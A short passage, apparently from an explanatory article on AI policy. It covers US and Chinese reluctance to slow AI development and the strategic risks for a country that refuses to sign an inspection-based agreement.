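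Neither the US nor the Chinese government is currently asking for a slowdown. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering", and Trump indicated that he was not interested either (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks Beijing's position reflects geopolitics and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

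Refusing to sign also leaves a country exposed. It can keep developing AI at full speed, but so can its rival, and either could still reach a capability that prevents the other from responding. Without inspections, the other might learn of that capability too late. A country that expects to stay ahead may accept this risk more readily than one that is seven months behind.
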